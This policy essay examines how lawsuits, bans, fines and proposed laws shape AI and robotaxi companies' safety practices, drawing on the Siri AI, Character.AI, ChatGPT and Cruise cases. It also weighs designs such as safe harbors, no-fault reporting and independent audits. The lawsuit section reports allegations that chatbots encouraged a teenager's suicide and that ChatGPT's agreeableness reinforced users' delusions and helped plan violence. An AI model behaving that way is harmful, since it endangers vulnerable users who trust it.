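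Apple doesn't seem to consider Siri AI itself dangerous, because it planned to offer the assistant to Europeans on Macs and Vision Pro headsets. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that its proposals would have supported other companies' assistants safely. The safety concern could be genuine, since an assistant that can read messages and operate apps could do a lot of damage if misused. Apple also has an obvious commercial reason to deny rivals' assistants the same access as its own.

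Some German commentators see the delay as a pressure tactic. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, found the delay less remarkable than the unusually sharp press release in which Apple blamed Brussels for it. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) calls the legal reason a pretext and argues that Apple could have released the assistant without certain extras, as Google does with Gemini. It also suggests that Siri AI may not have been finished, since the test version lacked many languages.

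A company can withhold a release both because it fears a fine and because it hopes disappointed customers will complain to the regulator. The terms of the eventual release would be better evidence of its motives than either side's statements. If Apple later gives rivals the access it called unsafe, with few new protections, its safety argument was probably weak. If it releases Siri AI only after building safeguards for rival assistants, the delay was at least partly caution. Meta resumed its training plan with extra protections, so that delay did some good whatever Meta's motive was.

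Memory of penalties can explain only part of this. Apple first held back AI features in 2024, almost a year before the Commission fined it €500 million under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025. At that point it could only have been anticipating a penalty under the act. By 2026 it had been fined for misjudging what the Commission would accept.

### Lawsuits over young users

In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She said he had become dependent on one of its chatbots. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide and helped him plan it. The table lists the main legal actions alongside the changes the two companies made.

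| Date | Suit or inquiry | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Florida mother sues Character.AI | Within a day, announced crisis-line messages, reminders after an hour of use and stricter filters for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI, and the state's attorney general opens an inquiry | Announced a separate model for teenagers that month, and added activity reports for parents in March 2025 |
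| August 2025 | Californian parents sue OpenAI | Promised parental controls the same day and launched them on September 29 |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies, and more families sue Character.AI | OpenAI announced a system to estimate users' ages, which it introduced in January 2026. Character.AI said in October that it would end open-ended chats for minors by November 25 |
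| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | Launched ChatGPT for Teens in August |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | Pointed to its existing protections |

The dates fit the idea that lawsuits produce safeguards, but they don't prove it. Character.AI couldn't have built new filters in a day, so it must have started that work before the mother sued. The boy had died eight months earlier, and the company may have been responding to his death or preparing for a lawsuit. ChatGPT for Teens came two months after Florida's suit but probably took longer than that to develop. Companies also faced possible new laws. The day before Character.AI announced its own restriction, two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors.

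The companies describe their motives differently. Character.AI was unusually direct about outside pressure. It said it was ending open-ended chats partly because regulators and journalists had asked how such conversations affect teenagers even when content filters work perfectly. OpenAI said in August 2025 that recent tragedies had weighed heavily on it and that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The admission gave outsiders a specific weakness to check, but it could also help the people suing OpenAI.

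Independent tests have found large gaps in these protections. For a September 2025 report by the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, adults posing as children talked to Character.AI's chatbots for 50 hours and counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The report came nine months after the company announced its model for teenagers. The groups campaign for stricter rules and decided for themselves what counted as harmful, but even if half their examples were doubtful, the filters still failed often.

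A *Washington Post* columnist tested OpenAI's parental controls soon after their launch and got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. An alert about a conversation on self-harm took about a day to reach the parent's account. The controls could still help families whose children don't try to avoid them. OpenAI's later age-estimation system addresses the new-account problem more directly because it doesn't depend on a parent linking an account.

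Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for teenagers probably removed more risk than any of the other changes, provided its age checks work. The company took a year after the first lawsuit to impose the ban, which also deprived teenagers of conversations that some enjoyed or found helpful. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle several families' lawsuits.

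On October 14, 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits, and British Columbia sued it in September. The company replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that policies should apply to the whole industry.

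The states want penalties and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI could respond to a complaint about medical advice by testing ChatGPT's medical answers, but it would be much harder to know when it had satisfied the demand about self-improving AI. The lawsuits are too recent to have changed much, but they follow Meta's settlement with other states over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). That settlement gives OpenAI a recent example of how expensive such cases can become.

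### Cruise and the missing footage

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, lost its California permits because of what it told regulators as well as how its cars drove. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met with regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise showed it video only up to the car's first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the full video. On October 24, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars weren't safe and the company had misrepresented safety information.

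Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In January 2024, the firm reported that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video, but that poor internet connections probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but never mentioned it aloud. The firm found no proof that the staff had intended to deceive anyone, but it criticized Cruise's leaders for an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

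Cruise fixed the driving fault quickly but found it harder to rebuild trust. In early November 2023, about five weeks after the crash, it recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a collision, so that a car would stay put instead of dragging someone. The chief executive resigned that month, and in December Cruise dismissed nine other leaders and cut about a quarter of its staff. It later resumed some driving with humans behind the wheel, but it never brought back its driverless taxi service. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension wasn't the only cause.

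Cruise paid $500,000 under its agreement with prosecutors, $1.5 million to federal safety regulators and $112,500 to a California commission. The three fines totaled about $2.1 million, a tiny amount compared with what General Motors had invested. A rival would have learned much more from Cruise's loss of its permits than from the fines.

It's unclear whether Cruise's rivals became more open after its suspension. In February 2024, Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, publicly explained its first recall, which followed two minor collisions with the same towed truck. That September, it launched a website with crash data that anyone could download. But Waymo had first published detailed crash data in 2020, three years before the suspension, and a company with a good safety record has a commercial reason to publish it. Tesla, which started a robotaxi service in June 2025, asked federal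 regulators that year to keep its descriptions of crashes confidential. A federal order had required companies to report crashes to regulators since 2021, so confidentiality would withhold the details only from the public.

Developers may have learned from Cruise to tell regulators everything, which they could do without telling the public any more than before.

### Specific complaints and broad bans

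Companies in these cases generally made changes faster when they knew exactly what to fix. Cruise knew which maneuver had injured the woman. Italy banned ChatGPT entirely, but the Garante then listed nine conditions, and OpenAI reported meeting seven of them within 17 days. It failed on the information campaign, which depended on the regulator's judgment. Apple and the Commission were still negotiating over Siri AI almost five months after Apple announced the delay, and had not agreed on what the law required.

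A ban creates urgency that a lawsuit often lacks. OpenAI was losing Italian users every day until it met the Garante's demands, whereas Character.AI could keep offering its chatbots to teenagers for a year while its first case moved through the courts. Combining a specific demand with the power to stop sales may therefore work best. The Irish regulator came close to this with Google and Meta, which both delayed their plans until they had answered its concerns.

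Four sets of cases are too few to settle the matter, and they differ in more than how specific the complaint was. The fastest safety fixes followed a death or a serious injury, when families and journalists were also pressing for change. These cases are among the best known, and companies may respond more slowly to complaints that few people hear about.

Specific complaints can produce narrow fixes. In November 2025, Stanford researchers and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested how ChatGPT and three other leading chatbots handled teenagers' mental health problems. The chatbots had improved at responding to explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, the subject of the best-known lawsuits. But they still missed signs of conditions such as eating disorders and psychosis, especially in long conversations.

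## Designing frontier AI rules that reward safety work

Lawmakers who want developers to look for hazards that haven't yet led to court cases have to change what a company expects to happen when it finds one. Aviation, pollution control and finance offer several ways to do this. Frontier AI developers have little experience with most of them, so the case for each rests mainly on theoretical models and the record of other industries.

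### A guaranteed level of care

A safe harbor is a legal promise to waive or reduce the penalty for a firm that has taken specified steps. It helps firms that can't tell how much care the regulator will demand. In the earlier example with a $50 million penalty and an average standard of $10 million, Birch spent about $14 million on safety when the standard deviation was $2 million, about $22 million when it was $10 million, and nothing when it was $20 million.

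If the regulator guarantees that a firm spending at least $12 million will pay no penalty, Birch spends exactly $12 million in all three cases, because spending less would expose it to the penalty again and spending more would gain it nothing.

The guarantee gives Birch a reason to try in the case where it had given up, but it also caps Birch's effort. With a standard deviation of 10, Birch's spending falls by almost half, even if its engineers know that spending 20 would make the model much safer.

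The regulator could set the safe harbor higher. With a standard deviation of 10, Birch's safety spending and expected penalties total 27.7 without any guarantee, so it would accept a safe harbor at 25. With a standard deviation of 2, they total only 15.1, so it would ignore the offer and keep spending 14.3. A demanding safe harbor therefore attracts only firms worried about what happens outside it. Lawmakers may be able to ask for more just after a crackdown than a few years later, when the memory has faded.

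There is some evidence that this kind of protection changes what companies do. In 1995, Congress shielded American companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turned out to be wrong, if they had included proper warnings. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found that high-technology companies published more forecasts the following year. But publishing a forecast costs much less than testing a model, and the law covered public companies across the country, so other changes that year could explain part of the increase.

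Critics of safe harbors expect firms to meet the requirements without improving safety. If any $12 million of spending counts, Birch can spend it on reports that nobody reads. Even a good list of tests can soon go out of date. Ohio's data security law deals with outdated requirements. Since 2018, it has given businesses a defense against some lawsuits over data breaches if they follow a recognized cybersecurity framework. When experts revise the framework, businesses have a year to comply with the new version.

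A regulator could also tie the safe harbor to results, for example by requiring an outside team to spend two weeks trying to defeat the model's safeguards and the developer to fix whatever the team finds. The safe harbor shouldn't cover hazards that the developer knew about and ignored. That exception alone would give Birch a reason not to look for hazards, so it should extend to those that a reasonable search would have found. Each of these conditions makes box-ticking harder but also brings back some of the uncertainty that the safe harbor was supposed to remove.

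### Penalties that grow with the violation

With a fixed penalty, Birch loses as much for missing the standard by a dollar as for spending nothing. The regulator could instead charge $5 for every dollar Birch falls short. If the standard is $10 million and Birch spends nothing, it would still owe $50 million. The table shows Birch's safety spending under each rule, in millions of dollars.

| Standard deviation | Fixed penalty of 50 | Fixed penalty, safe harbor at 12 | $5 per dollar short | $2 per dollar short |
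|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.3 | 12 | 11.7 | 10 |
| 10 | 21.8 | 12 | 18.4 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 12 | 26.8 | 10 |

At a rate of $5 per dollar, Birch keeps spending until the chance of falling short is one in five, so more doubt leads it to spend more rather than suddenly give up. At $2 per dollar, it stops when the chance is one in two, which is always at the average standard of 10, however unsure Birch is. The rate has to be high enough, because below about $1.45 Birch would spend nothing when the standard deviation is 20.

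Scaling fines to the severity of a violation can have little effect if the maximum fine is too low. California's SB 53 scales its fines this way but caps them at $1 million, which a developer that earns $20 billion a year could easily treat as an ordinary expense. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide revenue, or $600 million for the same developer.

Sliding penalties are hard to apply to AI because a regulator has to measure how far a developer fell short. An inspector can say that a factory discharged twice as much zinc as its permit allows. If a model gives dangerous answers to three of a thousand test questions, the developer's failure is much harder to measure, because its severity depends on the questions and the answers. And no fine a company could pay would match the harm from a catastrophe.

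The penalty can also depend on how the regulator learned of the problem. In the earlier example, Birch hid a fault because repairing it cost $20 million, while hiding it cost $6 million plus a 10 percent chance of a $100 million penalty, or $16 million on average. If the regulator doubles the penalty to $200 million for hidden faults only, hiding costs $26 million on average and Birch makes the repair. The regulator can still charge a small penalty for a fault that Birch reports and repairs, but if that penalty exceeds $6 million, Birch will go back to hiding.

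Sanchirico objected that punishing a cover-up leads those who still hide something to hide it better. Suppose Birch could spend another $9 million to cut the chance of discovery from 10 percent to 2 percent. With a penalty of $100 million, this would raise its total cost from $16 million to $17 million. But if the penalty for hidden faults were $200 million, thorough hiding would cost $19 million, which is less than the repair. Heavier penalties for hiding therefore work best when regulators have sources that the company doesn't control, such as its employees or outside testers.

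### Reporting a mistake without punishment

In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the next year to spread such warnings, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the program under the name Aviation Safety Reporting System.

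NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them, and the FAA may not use them to punish anyone unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a person who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still put the violation on their record. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations or people with another violation in the previous five years.

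Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have since sent in more than two million reports. It is hard to say how many lives this has saved. American airline travel has become far safer since 1976, but airlines also got better warning systems, engines and training over the same period, and there is no comparable national group of pilots who couldn't report. The reports also don't measure how common a mistake is, because people choose whether to send them.

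The EPA offers a similar bargain to companies. Under its Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, a company that finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and promptly corrects it can avoid most or all of the punitive part of the fine. The EPA can still take back whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes violations that did serious harm, repeat violations, and those the company was already legally required to monitor for.

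Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied who used the policy and found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. The threat of enforcement and the promise of immunity seem to work together, since a company that never expects an inspection has little to gain from reporting itself.

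In later work, Toffel and Short found that facilities that reported themselves then improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted their attention away from these facilities, which seems justified. But companies chose whether to report, so those that did may already have been planning to improve. Short and Toffel also found that facilities were more likely to keep promises to police themselves when they were heavily inspected. Facilities with a poor record were less likely to keep them, so the companies that regulators most need to hear from may be the least likely to change.

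Pfaff and Sanchirico were more skeptical. They found that the violations companies reported themselves were typically minor compared with those the EPA discovered, and more likely to concern paperwork than emissions. An AI developer might similarly report a late document but not disclose that its model had helped someone attack a hospital.

AI developers would need to trust whoever receives their reports. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic the June 2026 order. A developer could reasonably worry that a report to CAISI would reach the officials who can shut its models down. A separate body with no power to punish, like NASA in aviation, might receive more reports. It should also accept them from individual engineers, because a company's lawyers may not want to send one.

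Protection is too generous if a report always prevents punishment, because Birch could then release a poorly tested model and report each fault as customers found it. Rules can prevent much of this by excluding deliberate and repeated violations from protection. Excluding serious harm is more difficult for AI, because the most valuable reports are about failures that almost caused a disaster, and the developer may not know whether such a failure counts as serious harm.

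### Limits on emergency orders

A regulator sometimes has to stop a product before finishing its investigation. If nobody explains what was wrong, the punished company can't fix it and other companies can learn little from the order. In June 2026, the government did not publish its order to Anthropic or say which law it had used.

American aviation law shows that a regulator can act quickly and still have its decision reviewed. The FAA can revoke a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately if it believes there is an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether an emergency exists. The Board must answer within five days. If it disagrees with the FAA, the holder can keep flying during the rest of the appeal, which the Board must decide within 60 days.

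Time limits on shutdown orders are useful because the evidence can change. Suppose officials think there is a 30 percent chance that a fault in Birch's model is serious. If it is, the model will cause $100 million of harm for each day it stays online. A shutdown costs Birch and its customers $20 million a day but prevents $30 million of expected harm, so officials should order it at once. After five days of tests, they have found nothing alarming and lower the chance to 10 percent. The shutdown now prevents only $10 million of expected harm a day and still costs $20 million. An order that expires after five days unless officials renew it in writing makes them redo this calculation instead of leaving the order in place.

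Where the danger is less immediate, the regulator can first give the developer time to fix the fault. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or recall a general-purpose model, but it may first open a dialogue. If the developer offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Extra time suits faults that a company knows how to repair, but it would be a mistake if a model were already helping people break into power stations.

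Officials have good reasons to want secrecy as well as speed. A public explanation of how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers as much as rival companies. Advance notice would let people who wanted to misuse the model rush to do so before a restriction took effect. A company with good lawyers could use appeals to keep a dangerous product on sale.

The government could still explain its reasons to the developer confidentially when it issues the order, then publish a summary after the repair, much as security researchers wait to disclose a flaw until a company has fixed it. A reviewer with a security clearance could examine the evidence before then, but a reviewer who hears secret evidence about a possible catastrophe may be very reluctant to overrule the officials who presented it.

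### Trying a model on fewer people first

A limited release can reveal problems before everyone is using an AI model. Deciding how limited it should be is difficult because developers tend to be more optimistic about their products than the public is. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models this disagreement over two periods. In the first, a developer releases its product to everyone or only to some users. Wider use gives a better chance of learning how much harm the product does to others. In the second, the developer either releases the product to everyone or withdraws it.

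Suppose learning whether a product is good is worth $200 million to society, because a good product can then go ahead and a bad one won't. A trial with 10 million users is certain to reveal this, and a trial with 2.5 million has an even chance. The chance is the square root of the trial's size as a share of 10 million. On average, each user in the trial adds $20 more harm than benefit.

The best trial has 2.5 million users, costs $50 million, and produces information worth $100 million on average. But a developer that expects a net cost of only $10 per user would choose 10 million users. By the public's estimate, that larger trial would cost $200 million, as much as its information is worth.

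Fines for actual harm solve this problem only if the developer and the public agree about the risk. An optimistic developer expects small fines, so it still releases the product too widely. The regulator could instead charge a fee in advance, but the right fee depends on what the developer privately believes, so developers would exaggerate their worry to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that the regulator can avoid the problem by limiting the number of trial users directly, then approving or withdrawing the product after seeing the results. It doesn't need to know what the developer believes. If the uncertainty is small, it should allow full release immediately.

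Other industries already run limited trials. Guerreiro and colleagues point to the "regulatory sandbox" that Britain's financial regulator set up in 2015, in which firms test new services on limited groups of customers. More than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the idea. Governments have also let companies test driverless cars in defined areas. These examples show that trials are practical, but not that they achieve the model's best outcome.

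A trial could also reduce the fear of a sudden ban. A developer that has to withdraw a model after a trial disappoints fewer customers and has probably spent less on marketing, so it has less reason to hide what it found.

The model assumes that the developer can withdraw the product. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model learned in training. Nobody can withdraw a model after that, as Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out, so a public trial of such a model is a full release.

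Trials are also a poor way to find rare disasters. If one user in 10 million would use a model to build a weapon, a trial with 100,000 people has about a 1 percent chance of including that user. Someone with such plans could simply wait until the trial ended. Guerreiro and colleagues count tests in which hired experts try to provoke dangerous behavior as part of a trial. These tests would probably reveal more about such hazards than ordinary customers' use would.

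The choice of trial users matters as well as the number. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved companies resembled a trial, but those companies' use of the model could hardly show how it would affect lonely teenagers.

### Auditors and employees as sources

Regulators who rely on a developer's own reports can't reward careful work if the developer misrepresents its work. An auditor can help, but much depends on who chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

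The researchers assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limit, and the factories also reduced their pollution. The random selection makes this unusually strong evidence. AI auditors have a harder task, because they have nothing as well defined as smoke to sample a second time.

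Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. This arrangement is closer to Gujarat's old audit system than to its new one. Illinois could move toward the new one by assigning the auditors itself or rechecking some of their work.

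The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear way to verify that developers follow their own safety frameworks, a gap Illinois wanted to close. But an audit against a company's own promises is easier to pass if the company promises little, so an auditor might have to judge whether the framework is good as well as whether the company follows it.

Employees often know things that auditors don't think to ask about. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied who exposed fraud at large American companies. Employees exposed about 41 percent of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and about 14 percent in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards matter, not just protection from being fired.

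SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at AI companies and lets them sue if their employer retaliates, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains, but it offers them no reward. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group it covers and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The law mainly protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who comes across a hidden test result may have no protection.

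Employers object that whistleblowers can reveal trade secrets or misunderstand what they have seen. Managers who fear leaks may also share test results with fewer people, which would make the problem worse. Sending reports to a confidential government office addresses the worry about trade secrets, but it doesn't stop managers from withholding test results from their own staff.

### Current laws and proposals

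The table shows how the main rules and proposals for frontier AI stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Who checks developers | Penalties and power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State receives incident reports, no required audits | Up to $1 million per violation, no power to stop a model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | State receives incident reports, no required audits | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, no power to stop a model |
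| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Independent auditors that developers hire | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | European Commission can demand information and test models | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and recalls |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Auditors that companies hire | None |
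| FRONTIER Act | Bill, since revised | Independent organizations | Government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent organizations | Approval needed before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Government could block releases, with emergency orders and liability for some harms |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October 2026 | Evaluators who need no license | Government would have to persuade a court |

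The state laws have much in common. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that California and New York already required safety frameworks, assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of serious incidents, among other duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls such transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

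*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the evidence. The government then checks their disclosures. This could inform better laws later, but California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

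SB 53 gives developers mixed incentives. Under the law, a developer can be fined for failing to report a serious incident but not for the incident itself, so reporting is usually the safer choice. But it can also be fined for breaking its own safety framework, which gives it a reason to promise less in that framework. The law also didn't apply to a hack involving OpenAI's AI, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

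The EU comes closest to a safe harbor. Developers can use its Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, though this doesn't guarantee they will avoid a fine. Just Security objects that neither the Act nor the guidance specifies how far a company has to reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction.

The White House Accord has deadlines but no penalties. By December 31, 2026, each of the six companies is supposed to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. As in the old Gujarat system, the companies choose their own auditors.

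KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "almost a constitution" and that investors and founders were delighted with the government's approach. Advocacy groups including Consumer Reports were less impressed by voluntary promises, and in a September letter they asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government rather than the companies (ARI, 2026).

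Congress has passed none of the three main bills. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have required independent audits and incident reports under uniform national standards. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. The current Congress ends in early January, so supporters will have to reintroduce any bills it hasn't passed by then.

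*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the latest versions of the bills. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. That requirement is close to the second stage of a trial-release system, but from it alone a developer can't tell how many people may use the model before approval.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, which would go further. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, hold developers liable for unintended actions by their models that affect other people, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators could see a failed test before a company's lawyers had decided whether to disclose it, which would make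 the failure much harder to hide.

It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the safety standards are among them, then for well over a year officials could halt a model without developers knowing what they had to achieve. Companies would be in much the same position as in June 2026, except that the order would have a clear legal basis.

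Anthropic's draft has the opposite weakness. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but evidence strong enough for a court might arrive too late. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic has said it will rewrite a separate part that would override some state laws.

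Developers have little enforcement to remember. New York's and Illinois's laws haven't taken effect, and the accord carries no penalties. California has been able to fine developers since January and the European Commission since August, but neither appears to have publicly fined a frontier developer under these rules. Developers' expectations of both regulators will probably depend heavily on the first cases, including how clearly officials explain them.
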